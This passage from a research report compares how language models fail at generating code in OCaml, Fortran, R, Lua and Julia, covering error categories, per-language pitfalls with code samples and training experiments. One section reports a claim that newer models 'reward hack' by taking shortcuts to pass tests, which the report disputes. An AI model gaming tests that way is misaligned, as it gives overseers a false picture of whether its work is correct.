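In a follow-up test, Nogueira and colleagues showed the models the error messages and let them revise their programs up to twice. In Rust, compile errors fell by eight points on average, while wrong outputs rose by three. Some of the repaired programs presumably had faulty logic that the compile errors had hidden.

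A made-up example shows how far this can distort the counts. Suppose a model writes 100 programs in OCaml and makes the same mistakes in 100 Lua programs. In each language, 50 programs are correct, 20 have only a faulty method, and 30 mix up types. Half of those 30 also use a faulty method. The OCaml compiler rejects all 30, so the harness reports 30 compile errors and 20 wrong answers. Lua starts running all 30. If 10 crash and the other 20 print something wrong, the harness reports 10 crashes and 40 wrong answers.

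OCaml and Lua both have a 50% pass rate, but compile errors make up 60% of the failures in OCaml and none in Lua. Thirty-five programs use a faulty method, which is more than the number of wrong answers in OCaml and fewer than the number in Lua.

The table above includes Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which has the same number of parameters but specializes in code. In C++, compile errors fell from 26% with the general model to 11% with the coding model. In Python, where hardly anything counts as a compile error, crashes fell from 17% to 8% instead. The coding model is probably better at both languages in much the same way, but the improvement appears in a different column for each.

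A high rate of compile errors in OCaml or Fortran, or a low rate in Lua or R, is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has seen enough of the language. Comparing different models in the same language avoids this problem, and comparing languages with similar compilers, as Lang and colleagues did, largely avoids it.

A strict compiler could also lower the pass rate by rejecting programs that would have worked. Cassano and colleagues tested this in 2022 by running Codex's TypeScript programs without checking types first, and pass@1 did not change significantly. The type checker had therefore mostly been rejecting programs that would have failed anyway. This is one experiment with an early model, and OCaml is much stricter than TypeScript. For example, OCaml, unlike TypeScript, won't add a whole number to a decimal number unless the program converts one of them.

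### Syntax errors in familiar and unfamiliar languages

A syntax error is only one kind of compile error. It breaks the language's grammar, as a missing bracket does, so the compiler can't work out the structure of the program. Compilers for languages like OCaml and Haskell also reject programs with correct syntax, for example because the types don't match or a function doesn't exist.

Giagnorio and colleagues counted only grammar violations as syntax errors and called every other failure semantic, whether the program crashed or gave a wrong answer. They applied this split to the four models they had tested in nine languages, before giving any model extra training.

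Syntax errors were typically less than 10% of failures in high- and low-resource languages, but they were most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit. They made up about two-thirds of failures for GPT-4o, the best of the four models in these two languages, and up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam.

Java was an exception, with syntax errors making up about 30% of failures. GPT-4o solved 84% of the HumanEval problems in Java, so if 30% of its failures there were syntax errors, they affected about 5% of its programs. In Gleam it solved under 8%, so two-thirds of its failures is more than 60% of all its programs.

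Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Java has more syntax errors because it is verbose, with many required elements that the model must place correctly. The LeetCode results cast some doubt on this, since Java is just as verbose there but compile errors of every kind were only 11% of GPT-4o's Java failures. The two harnesses may combine the model's function with the surrounding code differently, and one extra bracket is enough to break the file, but this explanation is a guess.

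Models from 2024 and 2025 had evidently learned the grammar of Lua, R and Julia, and even that of Racket, which has only about 22,000 public repositories. The amount of code needed to learn a grammar may therefore lie between the 560 repositories that Gleam had in early 2024 and Racket's 22,000. But Racket is an imperfect test because its syntax closely resembles that of Scheme and other Lisp languages, which have been around for decades.

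Code with correct syntax can still contain other mistakes about the language, though. Under this split, a Lua program that calls a nonexistent function counts as a semantic failure, as does a program that takes the wrong approach to the problem.

### Sorting failures by their error messages

Error messages contain more detail than the four basic outcomes, and researchers have used them to sort failures into finer categories. Cassano and colleagues did this in 2022 for Codex's programs in Python, C#, Swift and Racket, but not for any of the five languages in this report. For each language, an expert read a sample of failing programs and listed the typical errors. Software then searched the harness's output from about 32,000 programs per language for the matching messages.

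Wrong answers were 65% of the errors in Python and 71% in C#, but only 46% in Swift and 35% in Racket, the two least popular languages of the four. References to names that don't exist were more common in those two, at 33% in Swift and 20% in Racket, compared with 11% in Python and 5% in C#. Some of these names came from Python, such as `return`, which Racket doesn't have. Racket files also begin with a line that starts with a hash sign, as Markdown headings do, and in 608 cases Codex went on to write a web page or Markdown text instead of Racket.

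Scarce training data may well explain these differences, but languages also differ in when and how they report errors. Swift's compiler checks every name before the program starts, while Python reports a missing name only when it reaches the line that uses it. Cassano and colleagues warn that some languages have more specific error messages than others. Python, for example, has its own message for infinite recursion, whereas a Racket program with the same fault runs until the harness stops it.

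*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does a similar analysis for Cangjie, a language that Huawei released in 2024 for apps on its HarmonyOS operating system. Like OCaml and Fortran, Cangjie checks types before a program runs, and it has very little public code. The researchers translated 248 tasks from two Python benchmarks into Cangjie by hand and gave them to six large models.

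Given only the task description, GPT-5 wrote programs that compiled in 5.2% of cases and passed the tests in 4.8%. Kimi K2 did best of the six models, with 18.1% compiling and 15.3% passing. Most programs that compiled also passed the tests. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the algorithms but can't write them in code that compiles.

One of the researchers sorted 788 of GPT-5's failed programs by hand and derived a set of error categories from them. Two other language models then used the compiler's or the program's error message to label every failure by all six models. These two models agreed on about 99% of the labels and reproduced almost all of the researcher's own.

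The table gives the results for the 1,414 failures when the models had only the task description.

| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Syntax from another language, such as a Python-style loop | 83.9% |
| Library functions that don't exist or that the program calls wrongly | 12.4% |
| Wrong types, or changes to values that can't change | 2.6% |
| Logic errors | 0.6% |
| Crashes | 0.4% |
| Duplicate definitions | 0.0% |
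| Timeouts | 0.0% |

The figure for logic errors is a minimum. Each program received one label, based on the error that stopped it, so logic errors in a program that the compiler can't parse are not counted. When the researchers added a short summary of Cangjie's grammar to the prompt, failures due to foreign syntax dropped from about 1,190 to 280. Logic errors rose from about 8 to 87 and type errors from about 37 to 154, even though total failures fell by a third.

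These were new attempts at the same tasks, so the earlier programs didn't necessarily have the same flaws. Many probably did, though, since the models hadn't changed and the grammar summary shouldn't have made their algorithms worse. Even with the summary, about 57% of the programs didn't compile, so the true number of logic errors could be well above 87.

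## Typical mistakes in each of the five languages

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find out what models misunderstand about OCaml and Fortran, the two languages in which their starting models solved almost nothing. They collected several faulty programs from a base model, then told o3 to ignore mistakes in the algorithms, look for misconceptions about the language and write 10 to 20 sentences of advice.

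The researchers wanted the advice for their training prompts, but it also works as a rough list of the model's mistakes. It has no counts, the sample was small, and some items are general style tips that may not match any mistake in the sample.

For R, the researchers wrote their own instructions about input and output. For Lua and Julia, they named only the version, because they found that naming the language was usually enough once a model solved at least 5% of the problems. The evidence on those two languages therefore comes mostly from how the languages work and what their users report. The short programs below are invented examples of the mistakes.

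### OCaml

o3's advice on OCaml starts with arithmetic. OCaml has one set of operators for whole numbers (`+`, `-`, `*`, `/`) and another for decimals (`+.`, `-.`, `*.`, `/.`). This program should read a total and a count and print the average:

```ocaml
let () = Scanf.scanf " %d %d" (fun total count ->
  Printf.printf "%.2f\n" (total / count))
```

OCaml rejects it, because `/` produces a whole number and `%.2f` needs a decimal. Changing `/` to `/.` doesn't help, since both inputs are still whole numbers. The program has to convert them as well:

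```ocaml
let () = Scanf.scanf " %d %d" (fun total count ->
  Printf.printf "%.2f\n" (float_of_int total /. float_of_int count))
```

In OCaml, `let total = 0` names a value that can't change, and `total = total + x` inside a function tests whether the two sides are equal. For a running total, o3 recommended either using a reference, created with `ref 0` and updated with `total := !total + x`, or passing new values to a recursive function. It also advised against fetching list items by position with `List.nth`, which walks from the start of the list every time. A loop that uses it to fetch each item in a list of 100,000 takes about five billion steps and will probably time out.

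In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) gave nine models the OCaml homework from a second-year course at McGill University, 53 tasks across ten assignments. After the compiler and automatic tests had checked the answers, two teaching assistants graded them by hand.

Syntax and type errors were the most common reasons that OCaml code didn't compile, and type errors increased in the more advanced material. Some of the weaker models also used the wrong comment syntax, as Qwen2.5 7B did in 7.5% of its answers. OCaml comments go between `(*` and `*)`, and a single Python-style `#` comment can stop a whole file from compiling. Other answers compiled but broke the rules of the assignment. GPT-4o used higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as arguments) in a homework that forbade them, and most benchmarks would have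 marked that answer correct.

Lang and colleagues wrote repair instructions for the OCaml problems they saw most often. Their list includes type errors, names that don't exist, a missing `in` or `->`, calls with the wrong number of arguments, and calls that omit a labeled argument, which the caller must name. It also includes unused variables and patterns that leave out a possible case. These last two normally cause only warnings in OCaml, but the researchers' style check treated every warning as an error.

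The Agnostics harness adds its own difficulties. It runs each program through utop, an interactive OCaml shell, with Jane Street's Base and Stdio libraries loaded. These don't affect a program that ignores them, but `open Base` replaces many standard functions with Base's versions. For example, the code to double every number in a list is `List.map double xs` in standard OCaml and `List.map xs ~f:double` in Base. After `open Base`, `=` also compares only integers. A program that mixes the two conventions gets a type error, even if each line would be correct under one of them. A program that opens Core, a larger Jane Street library, fails immediately because the harness doesn't install it.

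The shell also type-checks each definition just before running it, so the harness has no separate compile step for OCaml and a type error can turn up halfway through a run. It runs bytecode, which is slower than the machine code from OCaml's native compiler, so timeouts are more likely.

### Fortran

The advice on Fortran is longer, and much of it concerns things that Python does automatically. One is reading a list of numbers:

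```fortran
integer, allocatable :: a(:)
read(*,*) a
print *, sum(a)
```

A Python programmer would expect `a` to grow to fit the input. Fortran's `read` doesn't size arrays, and this one has no storage yet, so the program may crash or read nothing. It has to read the count first and reserve the space:

```fortran
integer :: n
integer, allocatable :: a(:)
read(*,*) n
allocate(a(n))
read(*,*) a
print *, sum(a)
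```

This only works if the input includes the count. Contest problems usually provide it, but problems that researchers convert from Python functions may not. When Boruch-Gruszecki's team converted MBPP, their instructions showed a grid as rows of numbers with no sizes. A Fortran program then needs its own code to read each line as text and split it up, whereas Python can do this in one short expression.

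Fortran strings have a fixed length, and Fortran fills the unused part with blanks. A 100-character variable that holds `abc` also holds 97 blanks, so a palindrome check that compares the variable's first and last characters compares `a` with a blank. The function `len_trim` returns the position of the last character that isn't blank, and o3 generated advice to call it before looping over a string.

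In Fortran, dividing one integer by another drops the remainder without warning, so `1/2 * base * height` always gives 0 because Fortran evaluates `1/2` first. Writing `0.5 * base * height` fixes it. Fortran's default integers also have a limit of about 2.1 billion, which contest answers often exceed, while Python's integers have no such limit. o3's advice to the model was to choose number sizes explicitly and to watch for overflow when raising integers to a power.

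Fortran arrays start at 1 unless the program says otherwise, so formulas that assume a start at 0 can give the wrong indices. In a heap, a tree stored in an array, the children of item *i* are at 2*i* + 1 and 2*i* + 2 if the array starts at 0, but at 2*i* and 2*i* + 1 if it starts at 1. A Fortran program can use the same formula as Python if it declares the array as `a(0:n-1)`.

To make up for Fortran's lack of dictionaries, o3 suggested `findloc`, which returns the position of a value in an array.

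o3's advice also contains mistakes. It opens with an instruction to use Fortran 90, but `findloc` was only added in Fortran 2008, and the variable-length strings it recommends were added in Fortran 2003. This did no harm because the harness's compiler, gfortran, accepts both by default. o3 also wrote that `character(len=*)` is legal only for a procedure's arguments, but it is legal for named constants too. Even a strong model's account of a weaker model's mistakes therefore needs checking.

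One of o3's tips to the model, never to print interactive prompts, has little to do with Fortran. o3 presumably included it because some programs printed a line such as "Enter n:" before reading their input. Textbook programs often do this, but in a test that compares output, the extra text makes a correct program fail.

### R

R's designers built it for people who analyze data interactively, and reading input that another program sends is awkward. Suppose the first line of input gives a count and the second line gives the numbers to add up:

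```r
n <- as.integer(readline())
x <- as.integer(strsplit(readline(), " ")[[1]])
print(sum(x))
```

The code looks reasonable, and a function called `readline` does read standard input in Julia and Python. In R, `readline` waits for a person to type something, and in a script it immediately returns an empty string. The program doesn't crash. Its last line of output is `[1] 0` whatever the input. This version works:

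```r
lines <- readLines(file("stdin"))
x <- as.integer(strsplit(lines[2], " ")[[1]])
cat(sum(x), "\n", sep = "")
```

R programs usually read input with `readline`, `readLines` (whole lines) or `scan` (separate numbers or words). The last two can read from different places, and the obvious choice, `stdin()`, means R's console, which isn't always the input that the harness sends. `file("stdin")`, with quotation marks, refers to the harness's input. This is the one portable method mentioned earlier, so Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues spell it out in their R prompt, with an example.

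Even that example, which reads one line with `readLines(con = file("stdin"), n = 1)`, can fail when a program repeats the call to get the next line, because each call opens the input again. If the input comes through a pipe, the first call has often loaded all of it into a buffer that R then discards, so the second call returns no lines. Reading all the lines at once avoids the problem.

The prompt also tells the model to use `cat` instead of `print`, because `print` puts a label such as `[1]` before the value. `cat` writes the value alone, but it can still change the format. For example, `cat(50000 * 2)` prints `1e+05`, which fails if the test expects `100000`.

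R may also be difficult for models because it has two dialects, base R and the tidyverse. Zhao and Fard trained several small code models on each dialect separately and on both together, and found that the models trained on both generally did worse than those trained on either one. The difference was largest when the models had to describe code in words. Zhao and Fard tested writing R only with other models, so their result is weak evidence that the dialects cause errors in generated programs. Models may still sometimes combine functions from one dialect with the conventions of the other.

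### Lua

Lua's standard library is very small, and a model that expects Python's or JavaScript's will call functions that don't exist:

```lua
local parts = io.read("*l"):split(" ")
local total = 0
for i = 1, #parts do
  total = total + tonumber(parts[i])
end
print(total)
```

Lua strings have no `split`, so the first line stops the program. The usual replacement is `gmatch`, which goes through the pieces of a string that match a pattern:

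```lua
local total = 0
for word in io.read("*l"):gmatch("%S+") do
  total = total + tonumber(word)
end
print(total)
```

Lua has no built-in sets or priority queues, and its patterns are simpler than the regular expressions of other languages. The JavaScript forms `total += x`, `continue` and `a != b` are not valid in standard Lua, where "not equal" is `~=`.

The Lua version can matter as much as the library. The harness uses LuaJIT, which rejects Lua 5.3's bitwise operators, such as `a & b`, as well as the `//` operator mentioned earlier. LuaJIT programs use `bit.band(a, b)` instead of `a & b`, but that call fails in standard Lua 5.3.

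Some differences between Lua versions cause wrong answers without any error message, so a program that is correct in one version could fail most of its tests in another. Many contest problems ask for a result modulo 1,000,000,007, so programs often compute `(a * b) % 1000000007`, where the product can reach about 10^18. Lua 5.3 has 64-bit integers and computes this correctly. Lua 5.1 and LuaJIT normally store every number as a floating-point number, which represents integers exactly only up to about 9 × 10^15, so the last digits of the product and the remainder are wrong. Printed output also differs, since `print(10 / 2)` gives `5` in LuaJIT and `5.0` in Lua 5.3.

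### Julia

Julia treats a loop in a file differently from one that a person types at its interactive prompt:

```julia
total = 0
for x in [1, 2, 3]
    total += x
end
println(total)
```

At the prompt this prints 6. If the same lines are in a file, as they are in a test harness, Julia stops with an error saying that `total` is not defined. In a file, an assignment inside a top-level loop creates a new variable that exists only in the loop, unless the program marks it `global`. Equivalent programs in Python, R and Lua work without any such marking. The usual fix is to put the code in a function:

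```julia
function main()
    total = 0
    for x in [1, 2, 3]
        total += x
    end
    println(total)
end
main()
```

The first program also worked in files until Julia 1.0 changed the rule in 2018. Older code is still online, and models may learn from it. Julia 1.0 also removed or moved several common functions. For example, `range` replaced `linspace`, and `mean` now requires `using Statistics`.

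Writing Julia as if it were Python causes other mistakes. Julia joins strings with `*`, not `+`, and single quotes hold exactly one character, so `'abc'` is a syntax error. List indices start at 1. Integers wrap around silently when they exceed 64 bits. The manual page *Noteworthy Differences from other Languages* also explains that a line continues onto the next only if the expression is incomplete. If a long sum breaks before a plus sign, Julia treats the first line as finished and ignores the rest.

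Julia programmers who use coding agents complain more about style than about errors. The first poster in *Idiomatic Julia code in AI generated code*, a 2026 thread on the Julia community's forum, writes that tools such as Claude Code often produce code that feels translated from Python or JavaScript. The poster's main complaint is that the code rarely uses multiple dispatch, Julia's central feature, which lets a function have different versions for different types of input. Another user saw Claude create an entire array just to add one to the first item of a different array.

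The users disagree about types. The first poster says that agents add type information too late, while another user set up a rule that rejects edits with overly specific types. A separate post, *Improving LLM-generated Julia code, especially for Makie visualizations*, reports that a smaller model's plotting code was "Python-like" and rarely ran. These are a few people's impressions, but they come from experienced users, and the thread covers recent models, including Claude Opus 5.

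### Habits from more familiar languages

A model can also write in the wrong language. *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on tasks in 16 languages, including Lua and R, and used software to identify the language of each answer. On one group of tasks, StarCoder2 15B used the required language only 74% of the time, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5 14B. The software was right in 98.2% of cases, so some of Qwen's apparent lapses may be detection errors.

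When the models answered in the wrong language, they most often used Python. The wrong-language answers to Lua tasks, however, were spread across many languages. In all ten models, more than 92% of the wrong-language programs had valid syntax.

On another set of problems, whose prompts named the language, seven of the ten models used the right one more than 99% of the time. The wording may not explain the whole improvement, since the problems were also different, but a complete switch of language seems fairly easy to prevent. Mixing languages within a program is harder to prevent, as the earlier results on Cangjie showed. This study didn't measure mixing, and it still counts a Lua program with one `+=` in it as Lua.

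Lang and colleagues checked whether models write OCaml, Haskell and Scala in an imperative style, changing variables step by step as most Python and Java programs do. They searched the programs for keywords that suggest this style, such as references and assignments in OCaml, and found them in 57% of GPT-3.5's OCaml programs, 42% of GPT-4o's and 80% of GPT-5's.

They interpret this as "reward hacking", meaning that newer models take imperative shortcuts to pass the tests, but that goes too far for OCaml. References, loops and arrays are ordinary parts of the language, and o3's advice includes using references and arrays. GPT-5 passed the tests on 52% of the OCaml problems, so at least 32% of its programs were both imperative by this measure and correct. It may use more loops partly because it solves harder problems, many of which need a table that the program fills in step by step.

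One of the paper's examples, an OCaml solution to a problem about brewing potions, has a more serious problem than its style. It declares `skill` as a list but reads the first item with `skill.(0)`, which works only on arrays, so OCaml would reject the program. The list type probably came from the starter code, which the researchers generated from Python templates, and Python uses the same notation for every kind of list. The functional rewrite that the paper prefers adds each new item to the end of a list, which copies the whole list every time and is slower than filling an array.

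### Missing knowledge and awkward set-ups

Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether the model knows the language. A program that prints "Enter n:", reads R input from the wrong place or loads a library that the harness lacks may be otherwise correct. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also left out their prompt hints when they scored the models, so a model that had learned Lua 5.4 wasn't told that its program would run under LuaJIT. The Fortran misconceptions are stronger evidence, because a program written as if `1/2` were 0.5 or strings had no trailing blanks will be wrong in any harness.

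Benchmarks that ask for a single function avoid the input problem, because the test code passes in the values directly. In Giagnorio and colleagues' comparison, which worked this way, models still scored 20 to 29 points lower on average in R than in Python. Reading input therefore can't be the only problem in R, although the translated tests had their own problems with vectors and lists.

OCaml results depend heavily on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned the top grade on 71% of the McGill homework, which required passing every test and following the instructions, so it clearly knows a good deal of the language. Its successor, Sonnet 4, solved 6% of the contest problems in OCaml with reasoning switched off.

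Contest problems are harder than homework, and the models may have seen the homework in training because it dates from 2022. But each contest program must also parse its own input and run in a slow shell with unfamiliar libraries. Rerunning the contest problems with ready-made input code and OCaml's native compiler would show how much of the difference in results comes from the set-up.

Similar doubts apply to newer models. *PerfArena* (2026) had models solve LeetCode problems in seven languages, with one attempt in each. Of the 1,287 combinations of model and problem, 89.2% passed in every language and 10.3% passed in only some. The paper notes that a mixed result may come from a mistake about the language, a timeout in a slower language or chance.

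## Training experiments on data quantity, language similarity and language design

Researchers have offered four explanations for why models do worse in languages such as Julia or Fortran than in Python. Models may see too little code in these languages during pretraining, and developers may lack the material to post-train models in them. The languages may also be too different from the ones models learn well, or inherently hard for models regardless of how much code exists.

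Benchmark scores alone can't separate these explanations, because a popular language usually has several advantages at once. Training experiments can separate them better because researchers can change the mix of code a model learns from and keep the rest the same.

### Scores and GitHub activity

The simplest evidence is a correlation in *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on about 14,300 exercises from Codewars, a website of short programming problems ranked by difficulty. The eight languages tested were JavaScript, Python, C, R, Julia, Fortran, COBOL and Solidity, a language for writing contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

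On a score that gives more weight to harder exercises, Python came first and JavaScript also did well. C and R did fairly well, Julia and Solidity were reliable only on basic exercises, and Fortran and COBOL were far behind. Scores rose with the number of times programmers uploaded changes to GitHub in each language.

Julia and Fortran fit the pattern less well. Julia was not among GitHub's 50 most used languages and Fortran sometimes made the bottom of that list, yet GPT-4o-mini did much better in Julia than in Fortran. GitHub activity is also only a proxy for the amount of training data, which OpenAI does not disclose. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by using StarCoderBase, a BigCode model with public training data. StarCoderBase's scores also generally rose with the amount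 of training code in each language.

The Codewars correlation should also be read with caution because GPT-4o-mini did not face the same problems in each language. Codewars has more exercises, especially hard ones, for popular languages. Barbero Jiménez also found about 38,500 public GitHub repositories with Codewars solutions, and the model did better on older exercises, whose solutions have had longer to spread. An approximate statistical analysis attributed 47% of the model's performance to exercise difficulty, 37% to leaked solutions and 16% to the language. As on the benchmarks discussed earlier, leaked solutions in popular languages may account for some of the correlation.

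### Changing the amount of code

Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*, tested the effect of data directly by training 15 models from scratch, with 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters, on code in 14 languages, including Lua, Julia and R. At each size, they trained one model on the languages in the proportions they had found online. They trained the other four on a more even mix, made by repeating code in the rare languages up to a limit of one, two, three or four passes. The total number of training tokens stayed the same, so adding Julia code meant using less Python or Java.

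The table shows pass@1, in percent, on a translated version of HumanEval. "Balanced" is the mix with up to three passes, which the researchers found best for writing code from a description.

| Language | Share of the unbalanced data | 1B unbalanced | 1B balanced | 4B unbalanced | 4B balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 36.95% | 3.8 | 2.8 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Python | 16.80% | 4.8 | 4.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
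| Lua | 1.39% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| C# | 0.49% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| R | 0.11% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Julia | 0.03% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 8.9 |

With the 4B model, Python's lead over Julia fell from about ten points to two. Much of that was because Python scored lower, but Julia's score nearly doubled. JavaScript, which is not in the table, scored 12.3% in both versions, which put it ahead of Python in the balanced one. The amount of training code therefore causes part of the gap.

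Averaged over the seven rarest languages, balancing raised pass@100 (the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes) by 112% for the 1B models, 68% for the 2B models and 19% for the 4B models. These are relative gains on very low scores. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues describe the results as small improvements, which is fair in absolute terms, since the 4B model gained only 1.5 points in R and 0.6 in Lua. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, the 1B model's C++ score was 3.2% with a limit of two passes, 1.5% with three and 2.7% with four, and nothing about C++ explains that dip.

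In popular languages, the balanced models' programs passed fewer of the tests, but hardly any more of them failed to compile or crashed. So when a model has a lot of Python to train on, removing some of it seems to do little damage to the model's grasp of the language's basic rules.

In another test, the models translated 370 Python functions, so the prompt already contained the method. The 4B model trained with up to two passes over the data did better than the unbalanced one in nearly every language. The chance that at least one of 25 attempts passed the tests rose from 17% to 25% in Julia, from 12% to 17% in Lua, from 4% to 11% in R and from 40% to 50% in JavaScript. Orlanski and colleagues suggest that writing code from a description depends more than translation does on having seen many different pairs of descriptions and programs, and repeating the data doesn't add new pairs.

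Results from Cassano and colleagues' 2024 paper support the same conclusion. They further trained the 1B version of StarCoderBase on human-written code from The Stack, making separate versions for Lua, OCaml and Racket. (For Racket they used code in Scheme, its close relative, because the Racket files were mostly documentation.) After three more passes through all the code, scores had barely risen in OCaml and Racket and had fallen in Lua. When they instead used six passes through smaller random samples, scores barely rose in Lua and OCaml and fell in Racket.

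The two experiments are consistent if models benefit from code they haven't seen before. Orlanski and colleagues' unbalanced models had seen very little Julia, so the balanced mix gave them new material. Most of the average gain in tests passed came with the first full pass through the rare languages, and a second pass added less than one percentage point. Cassano and colleagues gave StarCoderBase Lua and OCaml code it had already trained on. Extra passes through Python did help the larger StarCoderBase, but Python has far more code.

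It is hard to say how much new code would be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on code from many languages together and found that code models need much more data for their size than models of ordinary text. Of three models trained with the same amount of compute, the one with 2.3 billion parameters and 341 billion tokens predicted unseen code better than both a model with 6.4 billion parameters and 127 billion tokens and a smaller model with even more data.

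The Stack v2 has 1.8 GB of Julia after filtering, which is about half a billion tokens at three or four bytes each. That is a tiny fraction of 341 billion tokens, so a model of any useful size has to get most of its programming ability from other material. Luo and colleagues found that even English text helps when code is scarce, although it hurts once code is plentiful.

### How predictable each language is

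Some languages might simply be harder for a model to learn. For a second paper with almost the same title, *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models, each on a single language. The languages were Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. The models came in ten sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, and were trained on six amounts of data, from 2 to 64 billion tokens.

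Each model's score was its average loss per token on code it had not trained on. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A token given a 99% chance adds about 0.01, and one given a 50% chance adds about 0.69. A lower average loss means better predictions.

For each language, the researchers then fitted this formula to the results:

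```
loss = (Nc / N)^a + (Dc / D)^b + L∞
```

- `N` is the number of parameters in the model, and `D` is the number of tokens it trained on.
- `Nc` and `Dc` are constants that set the size of the first two terms.
- The exponents `a` and `b` determine how fast the loss falls as the model or the data grows. If `b` were 0.5, four times as much data would halve the middle term.
- `L∞` is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

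The first two terms shrink toward zero as a model gets bigger and sees more code, so the irreducible loss is an estimate of how unpredictable the language is. C# had the lowest irreducible loss, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to how strict the languages are. C# has a strict type system and consistent naming conventions, while Python programmers can write the same thing in many styles. Python had the largest exponents, so its loss fell fastest as models and datasets grew.

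This result fits poorly with the idea that models write Python well because Python is easy. If ease of prediction determined performance, models should do best in C# and worst in Python, but Python had the highest average score in Ivanova and colleagues' contest tests.

One reason for the mismatch is that much of what a model predicts has no effect on whether a program works. Python's irreducible loss comes partly from choices such as variable names, the wording of comments, and whether to use a loop or a one-line expression. A model can guess any of these wrong and still write a correct program. In Java, many tokens are almost certain, such as the `println` that usually follows `System.out.`, and these lower the average loss without making the problem any easier.

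The average loss per token also hides differences in program length. Suppose a Java program takes 200 tokens with a loss of 0.3 each, and the equivalent Python program takes 100 tokens with a loss of 0.6 each. The total loss is 60 for both, so the model assigns them the same probability, even though the average loss for Java is half that for Python.

Yang and colleagues also scored generated programs, and again found that a model does not always write correct programs in a language that is easy to predict. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens of equivalent programs in all seven languages, plus some English text, so that no language was scarce. On MultiPL-E, a benchmark of translated Python exercises, the model solved 40% of the problems in TypeScript, 37% in C#, 36% in JavaScript, 34% in Python and 15% in Java. With about 160 problems per language, only Java's score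 is clearly different from the others. C# and Java are both easy to predict, but the model solved more than twice as many problems in C#. Java's score may partly reflect how they arranged the training data. When they put each program next to its translation, Java rose to 32% and Python fell to 26%.

Python did not have its usual lead in this test or among Orlanski and colleagues' balanced 4B models. Both results suggest that the lead comes mostly from training data rather than from Python's design.

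Yang and colleagues tested none of the five languages in this report, and they say that extending the work to low-resource languages remains unexplored. It would be rash to extrapolate from the seven popular languages they tested. OCaml and Fortran are strictly typed, yet they had the lowest contest scores of the five. Either strict typing doesn't make these two languages easier for models, or the shortage of code outweighs its benefit.

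The results for R give a better reason to suspect that a language's own features matter. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, R had more than three times as much code as Julia, but the balanced 4B model scored 4.5% in R and 8.9% in Julia. One possible cause is that R has several ways to store a list of values. Another is the kind of R code that people publish, since a model learns little about writing a function that reverses a string from a script that loads a table and draws a chart. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

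### Help from similar languages

A model might write good code in a rare language if that language resembles a common one. Orlanski and colleagues trained an unbalanced 4B model that scored 9.9% in C# and 8.6% in Lua, although C# had about a third as much training data. They think that some languages benefit from transfer from Java, Python and C++, and C# closely resembles Java.

Julia's resemblance to Python could also explain part of the difference between Julia and Fortran. Qwen 3 32B did far better in Julia on the contest problems, even though The Stack v2 has more Fortran than Julia after filtering, so the amount of code can't account for the difference. Fortran's awkward input and text handling is another possible explanation.

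Yang and colleagues tested transfer between languages by mixing them in pairs. For each target language, they compared two models, each trained on 128 billion tokens. One saw 64 billion tokens of the target language twice, while the other saw them once, along with 64 billion tokens of a second language. They measured loss on the target language only.

For six of the seven languages, every partner language gave a lower loss than repetition. Java improved the most. Its loss was about 21% lower with C# as the partner, 12 to 13% lower with JavaScript, TypeScript or Rust, and 6% lower with Python. For Python, the seventh language, five of the six partners raised the loss by 3% at most, and Java lowered it slightly.

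The researchers take this as evidence that similar languages help each other most. The Java and C# pair supports this, but other pairs don't. JavaScript gained about 5.5% from Python but 4.7% from its close relative TypeScript. These gains are relative to a second pass through the same code, so some of the benefit may come from seeing something new. They are also gains in predicting code, not in writing working programs. The 64 billion tokens of the target language are over a hundred times what exists for Julia, so how much a truly scarce language would gain is unknown.

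In *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2023, published in final form in 2025), Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues covered many more languages, including Lua and Julia. They fine-tuned CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, to do a task in one language and then tested it in others. They trained 58 models this way and ran 1,808 tests. The table shows average scores between 0 and 1. For repair, the score measures how closely the model's text matches the correct program, because running code in so many languages was not feasible.

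| Task | Fine-tuned on the same language | Fine-tuned on another language | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two programs solve the same problem | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repair a faulty program | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Decide whether a program compiles or loads | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Name the kind of algorithm a program needs | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Baltaji and colleagues stress how much better fine-tuning on another language is than no fine-tuning. That comparison makes transfer between languages look better than it is, because a model without fine-tuning has never been taught the task. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of the gap between languages. It is only 0.04 for naming the algorithm, which depends on the method, but 0.23 for repairing a program, where the exact text matters. Knowledge of methods seems to transfer between languages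 much better than knowledge of the details.

Lua and Julia both benefited from fine-tuning on other languages. For repair, Lua's average rose from 0.20 without fine-tuning to 0.77, and Julia's from 0.29 to 0.72. JavaScript was the best source language for both in repair, and Ruby was the best for both in matching programs.

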